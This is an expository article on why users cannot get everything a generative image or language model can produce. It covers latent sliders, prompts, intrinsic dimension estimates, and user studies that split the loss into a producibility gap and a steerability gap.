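# Steering generative models: why people cannot obtain everything a model can produce

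## What does a person control when using a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from a large collection of images, texts or sounds to produce new ones. Such models draw illustrations, write letters and computer code, and read text aloud. They are very widely used. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week.

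Steering a generative model means choosing its inputs so that the output comes close to what one wants. The person usually supplies little, perhaps a sentence and a setting or two, and the model fills in everything else. That is often the whole appeal, but it becomes a problem when the person wants something particular. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants a picture of the street she grew up in. She prompts an image model over several rounds and gets a picture that is reasonably close, but then struggles to get any closer with words.

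### The generator and its inputs

A generator is a trained model that turns inputs into an output, and one line of notation covers all the kinds that matter here:

$$x = G(z, c)$$

The output is $x$. The user's input, such as a text, a slider position or a reference photograph, is $c$. The random part is $z$, a set of numbers that the computer normally draws anew each time. A single number, the seed, fixes that draw, so the same $c$ and seed give the same output. If Alice keeps $c$ but changes the seed, she gets another street that fits the same description.

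In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, $G$ turns a list of random numbers into an image in one pass. The adversary is a second network, which learns during training to tell generated images from real ones. Much of the research on sliders uses a GAN called StyleGAN. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes the original design, in which $z$ consists of 512 random numbers. An eight-layer network converts them into another 512 numbers, $w$, which adjust each of the 18 layers that build up the picture, from a grid of 4 × 4 pixels to one of 1024 × 1024. Separate noise images, one per layer, add random detail. This basic form has no $c$, so a user cannot request a particular picture and has to change $z$ or $w$ to get a different one.

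Vectors like $z$ and $w$ are called latent codes, and the space that contains them is the latent space. Small steps in this space should produce small changes in the image. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) introduced StyleGAN's successor, StyleGAN2, and added a training penalty that favours this smoothness. It also found that the new model made it easier to find a latent code for an existing image.

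A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers. StyleGAN2 computes it from 512 numbers, not counting the noise images, and a user typically sees a handful of sliders. *FreeStyleGAN* (2021) explains that one can instead feed a different $w$ to each of the 18 layers, for a total of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, which makes the same network much more expressive. The range of pictures a person can get from a network therefore depends partly on which of its inputs they can control.

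A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps. During training, the program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a real image $x_0$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as $t$ grows, and the network learns to estimate the noise from the mixture. To generate, it begins with pure noise, which plays the part of $z$, and takes away estimated noise step after step until a picture remains. The prompt, meaning the text the user types, enters at every step. A text encoder first turns it into numbers, the prompt embedding, and the network's attention layers match parts of the emerging picture to parts of that embedding. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do all this on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end.

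A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the program draws one. The prompt and the conversation up to that point are $c$, and the draws are $z$. StyleGAN generates a face from 512 numbers, but a finished essay has no such compact code, which is one reason research on sliders has mostly focused on images.

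### What Alice wants, what she can specify, what the model can make

Alice's intent is the view she remembers, but she can specify much less than that, such as a narrow street with brick terraces, a bakery on the corner and late afternoon light. Thousands of streets fit that prompt. Rajagopalan and colleagues write $x^*$ for the image in her head and $x^{p*}$ for the best one she can get with prompts, and they expect some distance between the two to remain.

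The producible set is all the outputs the model can generate. Alice's street may or may not be in it. Some things fall outside the set, or nearly so. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*, OpenAI acknowledged that its model at the time, since superseded, could struggle with origami guides, Rubik's Cube configurations and surfaces at an angle or out of sight. Alice needs a better model if her picture is outside the set, because steering cannot produce it, and a better way of asking if it is inside. Researchers measure these two problems separately, as a producibility gap and a steerability gap.

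It is hard to know which situation Alice is in, because nobody can measure how far a picture is from a memory. In the experiments of Rajagopalan and colleagues, a person instead picks a target image, so the distance between the target and the result can be measured. However, a target image is more definite than a memory like Alice's.

The design researcher Donald Norman described two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the work of figuring out what input will achieve one's goal, and the gulf of evaluation is the work of understanding what state the system is in. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) applies both to generative models. Which gulf is harder to cross depends heavily on the task. Alice can see at a glance that the bakery is on the wrong corner, so nearly all her trouble is with execution. Someone who asks a coding assistant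 for a to-do app can easily type the request but will have a much harder time checking that the program works.

Terry and colleagues add a gulf concerning the process. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in stages, which is not how people draw, so someone who thinks of making pictures in terms of pencil and paper would rarely know how to intervene partway through.

### From sliders to conversation

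In a traditional program, the user invokes each operation. In a drawing program, for example, the user builds a picture by moving the mouse to draw each line. With a generative model, the user describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the machine. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen has called this style of interaction "intent-based outcome specification".

The simplest slider interface gives the user one slider for every dimension of the latent space, which for StyleGAN2 means 512 sliders, many of which interact. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers have reduced this number. A tool called GANSpace applies principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, to StyleGAN's internal codes. Some of these directions correspond to features people can name, such as age, facial expression or hairstyle. GANSlider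 then assigns a slider to each of the main directions. SliderSpace brings sliders to diffusion models, but Li and colleagues note that these models lack the clearly defined axes of a GAN, and that users may find it hard to predict what a given slider will do.

Having few controls limits a person, but it also has an advantage. The features of an image or a voice depend on one another, and a person who had to set all of them would probably set some inconsistently. *Controlling High-Dimensional Data With Sparse Input* (Iliescu, Mohan and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for synthetic speech. Its model describes the delivery of a sentence by the pitch, energy and duration of each speech sound, or about 240 values for an average sentence of about 80 sounds. The user sets a few values, and the model is meant to fill in the rest to produce the plausible delivery closest to them. With about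 four values set, listeners preferred the result by four to one. However, the experimenters copied those values from another actor's recording of the same sentence instead of having a live user choose them. The test therefore shows the effect of a few well-chosen values, but not whether a user would choose them well.

Prompts replaced most of this for the general public. A prompt requires no knowledge of latent spaces and can cover any subject, but it gives imprecise control. Iliescu and colleagues place prompting at the coarse end of a range because changing the wording tends to alter the whole output. They place inpainting, where the user supplies information about a precise location in the image, at the fine end. Settings that were once separate from the prompt have since become part of it. The parameter list in OpenAI's *Create image* still includes a "vivid" or "natural" style setting,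 left over from models the company has retired, with a note that developers should describe the style in the prompt instead.

### The controls on offer in late 2026

That same parameter list shows fairly well what a developer can set today. The prompt can be up to 32,000 characters long. The developer can request one to ten images and set the size, background, file format, rendering quality and "complexity", which is the amount of planning the model does before it renders. The list has no seed, so a developer can request ten draws of $z$ but cannot keep one fixed while changing the prompt.

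Most of these settings concern the file or the amount of computation. Users specify the content through words and pictures, and the model fills in whatever those leave open. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* includes a prompt for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating in a packed stadium. The prompt doesn't mention the trophy, the uniforms or any lettering. At low complexity, the trophy has a crown on it. At medium, it has a laurel wreath, and crests appear on the shirts. At high complexity, a large banner moves from in front of the team to the stands. These differences don't matter to a user who has no preference about such details.

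Ordinary ChatGPT users have fewer technical settings but more ways to show the model what they want. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced a drawing tool, templates for common formats such as posters, and comments that the user places on the image. Developers can send reference pictures and a transparent overlay with a circle around the thing to change. For Alice, this is an improvement over a text box. She could sketch the layout of the street, upload an old photograph if she has one, and circle the house that looks wrong.

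She would also be holding a conversation, in which another model may rewrite her prompt before it reaches the generator. According to OpenAI's *image generation* guide, a language model that calls the image tool automatically revises the user's prompt. In the guide's example, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which leaves unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. The developer can read the revised text, but someone who sees only the picture could not tell which of its features came from the revision.

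Companies now put much of their effort into edits that leave the rest of the picture unchanged. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google's image editor, which also takes natural-language commands, switched in November 2026 to a model that is less likely to make changes the user didn't request. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that repeated edits can still alter details the user meant to keep, and advises anyone who needs a region to stay identical to paste the edit into the original image.

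People control a text model mainly through the conversation. Developers can also set how much the model reasons before it answers. For language models that write vector drawings as code through OpenAI's interface, OpenAI lists seven levels of effort, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. As with similar settings for images, this changes how much work the model does, but the subject of that work still depends on the words it is given.

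### Four places where intent can be lost

Alice's attempt to turn her memory of the street into a picture can fail at four points, and the remedies differ. For example, an extra slider does not help someone who cannot say what is wrong with the picture.

A person may have too few controls to reach everything a model can produce. Six sliders, for example, cannot reach every point of a 512-dimensional space. Prompts are less clearly limited in this way, since 32,000 characters are enough to distinguish an enormous number of streets. Rajagopalan and colleagues argue that the space of images has far more dimensions than language, so any given prompt fits many images. This is true of the prompts people write, but a longer prompt might still narrow the range. For text, the limits discussed next are probably tighter.

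Alice may be unable to describe what she wants. She would recognise the right proportions for the houses or the right colour for the light at once, but she may have no words for them, or may not notice them until a picture gets them wrong. Researchers call part of this difficulty the gulf of envisioning.

The model may not follow a user's statement of what they want. Rajagopalan and colleagues expect some of these failures to come from imperfections in the models that link language to images. A user can also point to the region to edit by supplying a mask that outlines it, but OpenAI describes the mask as guidance and says the model may not follow its exact shape.

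Finally, a complete statement may take more effort than the result is worth. Terry and colleagues observe that even a to-do app takes a fair amount of detail to describe fully, which is why people type five words and see what comes back. For a precise local change to an image, OpenAI recommends naming the surrounding objects, camera angle, contrast and saturation that must stay the same, and repeating the details to preserve with each further edit. Following this advice, Alice would have to describe much of the street just to make the front door green.

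## What can a small number of controls not reach?

The effect of having too few controls is the easiest to calculate of the four things that can go wrong for Alice. Suppose an output is a point on a sheet of paper. Alice starts at (0, 0) and wants to get to (3, 4), but her only control is a slider that changes the first coordinate. The best setting is 3, which gives (3, 0). The remaining error is 4, and no setting reduces it, because the slider has no effect on the second coordinate. The slider has reduced the squared distance to her target from 25 to 16.

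The slider could also move the point along a curve, but a curve is still one-dimensional and misses almost every point on the sheet. More generally, a smooth map from $k$ controls produces a set of at most $k$ dimensions, however many dimensions the output has. "Smooth" only needs to mean that, for some number $L$, moving the controls by a given distance never moves the output by more than $L$ times that distance. To see why this is enough, we can cut the range of each slider into $n$ equal steps, which gives $n^k$ small boxes of settings. The generator turns each box into a patch of outputs at most $L$ times as wide. About $n^k$ small patches therefore cover everything the sliders can produce, whereas covering a solid region of $D$ dimensions would take on the order of $n^D$ patches.

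Mathematicians call such maps Lipschitz. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that almost all neural networks are chains of Lipschitz maps, so the dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this fact in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* to make sets of pictures whose dimension they could cap. They fixed at zero most of the 128 latent numbers in BigGAN, a GAN. With ten left free, its pictures of basenji dogs form a set of at most ten dimensions, although each picture has 49,152 pixel values.

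This argument rules out reaching most targets exactly, but it doesn't rule out getting close to them. A long enough curve can wind back and forth across a sheet of paper and pass within a millimetre of every point on it. A slider that moved the output along such a curve would be unusable, though, because the slightest movement would send the output to the other side of the sheet.

### Ten sliders in 512 dimensions

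How much does a handful of sliders achieve in a large latent space? Suppose the designer picks $k$ directions at random, all perpendicular to one another, in a space of $D$ dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to the target is the sum of the squared distances along any $D$ perpendicular directions. Random directions favour no part of the space, so each accounts on average for $1/D$ of the total. If the user then sets all $k$ sliders perfectly, the average fraction of the squared distance that remains is

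$$1-\frac{k}{D}.$$

With ten sliders in StyleGAN2's 512 dimensions, this is 98%. The distance itself shrinks by only about 1%. Removing half of the squared distance would take 256 sliders. (Distance in latent space is only a rough guide to how different two pictures look, so these figures describe the codes better than they describe what Alice would see.)

Designers can do much better than this by choosing the directions well. Latent codes vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, which is what makes principal directions like GANSpace's useful. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, then $k$ sliders along the first $k$ of them remove, on average over typical targets,

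$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_D}$$

of the squared distance. This equals $k/D$ if all the variances are the same. Otherwise it is larger, and it can be far larger if a few directions dominate. The gain is an average, however. If Alice cares about something that varies little from one street to another, such as the pattern of cracks in a particular wall, it may lie almost entirely in directions that have no slider.

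Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022), in *GANSlider*, gave people between one and ten sliders that changed StyleGAN2 faces along the top principal directions. Each target was a random face shifted by random amounts along those same sliders, so a perfect solution always existed. The study tested whether people could find it, which was harder with more sliders. Alice has no guarantee that a perfect solution exists, so her situation is closer to the test by Li and colleagues, whose targets were randomly sampled pictures of wild animals that eight sliders might not be able to match.

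Li and colleagues also improved on the principal directions by computing them separately for each neighbourhood of the latent space. Six local directions fitted the codes more closely than eight global ones. However, the user first has to find the right neighbourhood, and it takes more neighbourhoods to cover the space when each has fewer sliders.

### Counting settings instead of dimensions

We can also count the possible outputs. Ten sliders with 20 settings each give $20^{10}$ combinations, or about 10 trillion. Choosing one of them conveys $\log_2 20^{10} \approx 43$ bits, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Viewing one picture for each combination, at one per second, would take over 300,000 years.

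Ten sliders can produce many pictures, but all the pictures lie on the same ten-dimensional surface. Setting each of the 512 coordinates to one of 20 values would take about 2,213 bits. The sliders supply a fraction $k/D$ of that, or 2%.

Dimension counts are also idealised. A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so a real slider has a finite number of settings and, strictly speaking, a finite set of points has dimension zero. This hardly matters for sliders, because neighbouring settings are close together and give similar pictures.

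Consecutive seeds, such as 41 and 42, give unrelated noise, so someone who tries one seed after another jumps around the latent space instead of moving along a surface. They may land close to what they want by luck, but a near miss with one seed doesn't help them choose the next.

Prompts are discrete too, since they consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Schulte and Rügamer show that the internal representations a language model computes from finite sequences of tokens have dimension zero. Prompts still give people some control, so bits are a better measure of a prompt than dimensions. For a mixture of prompts, seeds and sliders, neither bits nor dimensions are easy to count on paper, so researchers sample outputs to estimate what is reachable.

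### What repetition recovers

Suppose the ten sliders get new random directions after every round, and the user sets them perfectly each time. Every round leaves on average $1-10/512$ of whatever squared distance remained, so after 100 rounds the fraction left is

$$\left(1-\frac{10}{512}\right)^{100}\approx 0.14.$$

The user has now made 1,000 adjustments, almost twice the number of dimensions, and is still 37% of the original distance away, because random directions overlap with earlier ones and part of each round repeats earlier adjustments. If every new set were perpendicular to all the previous ones, 52 rounds would cover the whole space and no distance would remain. Drawing new directions is still far better than keeping the same ones, and some methods that search by asking people to choose among samples rely on it.

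Once the user has found the best setting of the ten sliders, adjusting them again cannot reduce the error. The remaining error is perpendicular to all ten directions, just as the error of 4 was perpendicular to the slider's direction on the sheet of paper.

However, sequences can help even with fixed controls if the effect of a control depends on the current state. A car has two controls, the steering wheel and the pedals, but its position in a car park has three coordinates: two for its location and one for the direction it faces. Neither control moves the car sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways in three steps. The driver reverses with the wheel turned one way until the car has swung through 30 degrees, reverses with the wheel turned the other way until the car is straight again, and then drives forward. If both curves have a radius of 5 metres, reversing moves the car 5 metres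 back and about 1.3 metres to the side. Driving 5 metres forward then puts the car 1.3 metres to the side of where it started.

This works because the direction the pedals move the car depends on which way it is facing. An ordinary latent slider, however, moves the code in the same direction wherever the code is, so the movements add up in any order and the code never leaves the flat ten-dimensional slice it started in.

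Robot arms show both cases. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) studies arms with seven joints that people with disabilities operate with a two-axis joystick. Usually the user switches between modes, so that the joystick controls horizontal position in one mode, and height and one rotation in another. This is like getting fresh directions from a fixed list, and it is laborious, since cutting off a piece of tofu and stabbing it with a fork takes at least four switches. Principal component analysis can replace the modes with one fixed map from the joystick to the joints, but then the arm can move in only two directions of its seven-dimensional joint space. Losey and colleagues instead trained a network that takes the arm's current state into account, so the same push on the joystick can move the arm differently depending on its position.

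Conversational image editing is probably more like the car than the slider, because the model applies each request to the current picture. "Move it to the left" has a different effect once the previous request has changed what "it" is.

### How many dimensions do pictures need?

On the sheet of paper, the slider failed because it pointed in the wrong direction. A single slider along the line through (0, 0) and (3, 4) would be enough if everything the user might want lay on that line. Similarly, real pictures might occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. Random pixels almost never look like anything, and a photograph usually stays plausible under small changes in brightness or contrast. The intrinsic dimension of such a set is the number of variables needed to describe it locally.

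Pope and colleagues estimated this number for several collections of images. Their method uses the distances from each picture to its nearest neighbours. On a $d$-dimensional surface, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of pictures inside it by about $2^d$, so in high dimensions most of the neighbours are at nearly the same distance. If $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour and one looks at $m$ neighbours, the estimate at one picture is

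$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\log\frac{T_m}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

The estimated dimension of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of object, was between 26 and 43, depending on $m$, although each picture had 150,528 pixel values. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the estimate was 9 to 26. If these numbers are right, a few dozen well-designed controls could cover most of what varies in ordinary photographs. *MGPO* (2026) still cites the ImageNet range and adds that pictures of a single class typically have a lower dimension.

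These numbers are probably too low. Pope and colleagues had checked their method on BigGAN pictures with ten free latent numbers and got estimates of around ten. But in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) found that the same kind of estimator becomes inaccurate at higher dimensions, giving between 34 and 40 for synthetic pictures with exactly 100 degrees of freedom. Schulte and Rügamer found that the underestimate grows drastically with the true dimension.

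Stanczuk and colleagues used a diffusion model instead. Near the surface on which the pictures lie, the model removes noise in the direction that leads straight back to the surface. They added a little noise to a picture many times, collected these directions, and counted the independent ones. The remaining independent directions run along the surface, and their number is its dimension. The method estimated 98 and 100 dimensions for two kinds of synthetic picture with 100 degrees of freedom. For small pictures of handwritten digits, it estimated 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, whereas the nearest-neighbour method had given about 14 for the whole collection.

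*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) also used diffusion models and estimated about 130 dimensions for the digits and 170 for small pictures of clothing. These estimates depended strongly on the type of network. They also depended on scale, just as a thin doughnut looks like a one-dimensional ring from far away. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on a seemingly easy case, pictures of a sculpted face in which only the lighting and two camera angles varied. The answer should be 3, but the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26.

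A model's distribution may not have the same dimension everywhere. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a model on small ImageNet pictures and found that the local dimension varied greatly with the content of the image. Around some images, the model's distribution extended in every possible direction.

I think all of these figures are higher than the number of sliders a person needs. Intrinsic dimension includes every kind of variation, even in textures that Alice would never notice. Once she has typed "a narrow street with brick terraces", she also needs sliders only for the ways such streets differ.

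However, if the surface is curved, the number of straight sliders needed can be much higher than its dimension. Stanczuk and colleagues give an extreme example, a curve whose 100 coordinates are $\sin t, \sin 2t, \dots, \sin 100t$. The curve is one-dimensional, so a single control that followed $t$ would reach all of it, but a method that looks for straight directions estimated its dimension as 98.

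### Reach and editability

Exposing more inputs may let a person reach more of what a model can produce, but research on GAN inversion shows a drawback. Inversion means finding a latent code from which the generator reproduces a given picture, usually to edit that picture afterwards. If Alice had an old photograph of her street and a StyleGAN trained on streets, inversion would give her a starting point much closer to her target.

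For many real photographs, no ordinary code (a single $w$ shared by all layers) gives an accurate reproduction. Separate codes for each layer can reproduce far more of them, but the results can be harder to edit well. In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) generated a picture of a car from an ordinary code, then used inversion to find separate codes that gave almost the same picture. The same edits looked good when applied to the ordinary code but warped the car when applied to the separate codes.

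A likely explanation is that StyleGAN learned to make pictures from ordinary codes, and the extra freedom allows combinations of inputs that were rare or absent in training. With these combinations, a direction that used to change only the colour may change other things too. Tov and colleagues found a gradual trade-off in which codes closer to the ordinary ones gave better edits but a worse match to the original photograph. They therefore trained a network to find codes that differ little between layers and that each resemble an ordinary code, which improved editing with a small loss of accuracy.

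Another option is to change the generator. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) keeps an ordinary, easily edited code and adjusts the network until that code reproduces the photograph. This adds Alice's street to the producible set instead of giving her more controls for finding it. But according to *Robust GAN inversion* (2023), changing a network's parameters can damage the quality of its pictures, so the adjustment needs its own constraints.

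## How much of what a model can produce do people obtain?

The calculations above assumed a user who sets every control perfectly. Real users rarely do, so a model may be able to produce a picture that no user obtains. This loss is hard to measure because a failed attempt looks the same whether the model could not make the picture or the user could not steer the model to it.

In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) worked out a way to separate these causes and tried it on image and language models.

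### Splitting the loss in two

Let $r(x)$ be the reward, meaning how much a particular user would value the output $x$. Let $X$ be all possible outputs, $S_m$ the producible set of the model $m$, and $h$ the output the user ends up with. Write $r^*_X$ for the highest reward available anywhere in $X$ and $r^*_{S_m}$ for the highest reward available inside the producible set. The user's total loss is $r^*_X - r(h)$. Subtracting and adding $r^*_{S_m}$ splits it into two parts:

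$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{\left(r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}\right)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\left(r^*_{S_m} - r(h)\right)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Neither part can be negative. The best of all outputs is at least as good as the best one the model can make, which is at least as good as $h$, since the model made $h$.

Suppose Alice would give a perfect picture of her street 100 points and the best picture the model can make 90. She stops at a picture she gives 55. The 45-point shortfall consists of a producibility gap of 10 and a steerability gap of 35. Widening the range of pictures the model can make would recover at most 10 points.

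A small gap of one kind does not imply a small gap of the other. A program that always shows the same picture has no steerability gap, since every user obtains the best output it has. Another model might be able to produce everything anyone could want, yet its users might get terrible results. Standard quality scores for image models, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance, compare the model's pictures with real ones but do not measure whether anyone was trying to get the pictures the model produced.

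To measure the steerability gap directly, one would need to know $r$, which is in the user's head, and then search the whole producible set for its maximum. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems with a reproduction task. The model generates a goal image $x_g$, and a person has to get the same model to produce it again. The instructions therefore fix the reward:

$$r(x) = -d(x_g, x),$$

where $d$ is how different two pictures look to other people, and a picture differs from itself by zero. The highest possible reward is 0, and $x_g$ attains it. Because $x_g$ came from the model, it lies in $S_m$, so $r^*_X$ and $r^*_{S_m}$ are both 0 and the producibility gap disappears. The steerability gap is simply $d(x_g, h)$, the visible difference between the goal and what the person got.

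### Five attempts at a picture

Vafa and colleagues ran this test on ten text-to-image models, including four versions of Stable Diffusion, two of Flux, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Each model generated its goal images from randomly chosen captions in a public dataset. The 277 participants worked on 554 goal images and had five attempts at each. They saw the image each prompt produced and could revise the prompt before the next attempt.

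Other people then judged the 2,770 results, imagining that they had tried to generate the goal image and got the result instead. They would have been unsatisfied in 60% of cases, and very unsatisfied in 27%. They would have been very satisfied in only 10%. These figures include first attempts as well as last ones, so they aren't the failure rate of finished work.

Revision helped only modestly. Judges found the fifth picture closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%. With 554 goals, the sampling error on the 62% is only about two percentage points, so people did improve on average. The rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash. Bentley (2025), in *The Steerability of Generative Models*, a thesis on the same work, concludes that steering does not reliably improve with more attempts. That is fair for an individual user, since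 almost four in ten would have done better to keep their first picture.

The judges also read each prompt and decided whether it better described the goal or the picture the model had made from it. They chose the goal for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts. If a person described the goal correctly and the model followed every word, the prompt would fit both pictures equally well, and the judges would split about evenly. The 54% is close to an even split, so the 62% is better evidence that models failed to use what people told them. A likely reason for the increase is that people added details as they went along, and the models didn't render all of them. The figure rose from 46% to 70% with Ideogram 2 Turbo but fell slightly with DALL-E 3.

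Each goal image had been generated from a caption, so at least one prompt could produce it with the right seed. Participants could therefore have reached these goals through language, but they either didn't find the words that worked or found them and drew an unhelpful seed.

### How much of the improvement is luck?

The results look better when each person's first picture is compared with their best. The best attempt scored on average 23% higher than the first on DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two pictures look. However, the best of five attempts will usually beat the first even if the person learns nothing.

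Vafa and colleagues estimated the contribution of luck by having GPT-4o revise prompts without access to the goal or to the picture that the first prompt had produced. For 100 of the five-attempt sequences, they gave it only the person's first prompt and asked for more detailed variations. They generated a picture from each variation and measured how much closer the best one came to the goal than the person's first picture, counting the improvement as zero if none was closer. The improvement was 52% of the human one with four variations, the same number of revisions that people had, and 87% with 20.

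These two numbers fit a simple model of luck well, so GPT-4o's rewrites behaved much like random draws. Suppose the similarity scores of all the pictures are independent draws from one bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the best of 5 draws beats the first by $1.16\sigma$, and the best of 21 beats it by $1.89\sigma$. The ratio between these advantages is 0.62, and the ratio between the two blind results is 52/87, or 0.60.

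The human participants do better by the same calculation. Matching what they achieved with four revisions would take the best of roughly 40 to 50 such draws. They clearly learned something from the pictures they saw, although they could have made half of their gain without learning anything.

Blind rewriting is an imperfect measure of how much improvement comes from chance. GPT-4o was asked to add detail, which may help on its own. Most of the models also used a new seed each time, so resubmitting the first prompt unchanged would have produced some improvement too. Random variation helps only if someone picks the best result, which is easy for a person who can see the goal. Vafa and colleagues also tested steering by suggested images, which improved results more than twice as much as rewriting prompts did.

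### The same test with headlines

For language models, the goal was a news headline that the model had rewritten in a particular style and tone. Participants saw both headlines and had five attempts to instruct the model to turn the original into the goal. They could not use words from the goal unless those words were also in the original, which prevented them from typing the goal and asking the model to repeat it.

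In one example, the original headline was about what James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before, and the goal was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the model's first headline already included the words "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". The participant added instructions in each later round. The last headline, "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", now included the son's first name but no longer sounded scholarly.

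Across 62 participants, 118 goals and five models, raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the headlines. They preferred the last headline to the first 47% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The ban on words makes this an unusual test of writing, because someone who knows exactly which sentence they want can normally type it without a model. The participants were more like someone who would recognise the right tone but can't name it. The experiment shows that such a person may give repeated instructions about style without getting closer to it, at least with models like GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which several generations of better models have since replaced.

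### Fewer seeds, easier steering

If a model could produce fewer pictures, people should find it easier to get the one they want. Vafa and colleagues tested this by comparing the normal version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which chooses among about 4.3 billion seeds, with versions limited to one, two or three seeds.

With a single seed, the goal image and all the participant's attempts start from the same noise, so someone who writes roughly the right prompt has a good chance of getting roughly the right composition. With two seeds, each attempt has an even chance of starting from the same noise as the goal image. As expected, participants' images were closer to the goal image when there were fewer seeds.

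To measure how much limiting the seeds reduced what the model could produce, the experimenters took 50 pictures from models outside the Stable Diffusion family and searched for the closest match that each restricted version could make. They tried variations of the original prompt with the permitted seeds, up to 30 combinations per picture. Versions with fewer seeds produced worse matches. This direction was certain in advance, because removing seeds can only shrink the set of pictures a model can produce, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A version with one seed may have had fewer combinations to try, and more tries improve the best match for the same reason that they improved the blind rewrites.

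The trade-off makes it harder to rank models with the benchmark. The goal images for each model come from its own output, so users have an easier task when a model's images all look alike than when they vary widely. Still, more capable models were not necessarily harder to steer. DALL-E 3 was much more sophisticated than DALL-E 2, and its users came closer to their goals, with an average DreamSim similarity of 0.62 compared with 0.52. The other eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.70.

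Participants could not know the seed behind the goal image, which might make the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues repeated the study with the eight models that accept a seed and let participants choose it, so they could keep a seed whose style they liked. The choice made no measurable difference to average similarity, which was 0.674 with it and 0.672 without it.

The seed still matters despite that result, because the right one was only one among billions. The single-seed version shows how much easier the task becomes when the noise is right. Some of the measured steerability gap therefore comes from details that no reasonable prompt would determine. The picture that the original caption produces with a new seed would be a fairer benchmark than a perfect copy.

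### When the target may be out of reach

In earlier, larger experiments, people also tried to recreate pictures, but there was no guarantee that the model could produce them. *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023) used an online game in which players wrote prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely each picture matched the target. Between March and May 2023, players made 51,026 attempts at 191 targets.

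The game used a fixed seed, which removed one source of luck and made the effect of editing a prompt easier to see. On average, an edit raised the score 48.6% of the time, left it essentially unchanged 10.2% of the time, and lowered it about 41% of the time. Yet the average score rose from 51.9 for players' first prompts to 70.3 for their last. Small edits that succeed only slightly more often than they fail can still add up over about nine attempts, especially when players can see the score and return to a better prompt.

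Vodrahalli and Zou define steerability as the expected number of attempts it takes to get a good score. They sort scores into five bands and count how often players move from each band to each other band. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that an attempt in band $i$ is followed by one in band $j$, the expected number of further attempts from band $i$ is

$$t_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\,t_j,$$

with $t = 0$ for the top band, which starts at 81 points. This measure has an obvious practical meaning, but it depends on the scoring program. The program compares pictures using CLIP, a network that converts pictures and texts into vectors, and its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with players' own ratings.

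It also mixes the two gaps. Many of the targets were real images from Wikipedia, and nothing ensured that Stable Diffusion could produce them. Players probably could not have reproduced even the AI-generated targets exactly. The designers made each of these with one seed and gave players a different one, chosen from 50 because its image came closest to the target when they entered the original prompt. A player may therefore have missed a perfect score even with a perfect prompt.

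Steering nevertheless seems to have been a large part of the problem. Players needed fewer attempts for real images than for AI-generated ones, although the model had never produced the real ones. Vodrahalli and Zou suggest this is because prompts for AI art often name particular artists and styles, which most players would not know. GPT-4, which could see the target and the score, also did at least as well as the human players in every category of picture, so there were evidently good prompts that people could have written but did not.

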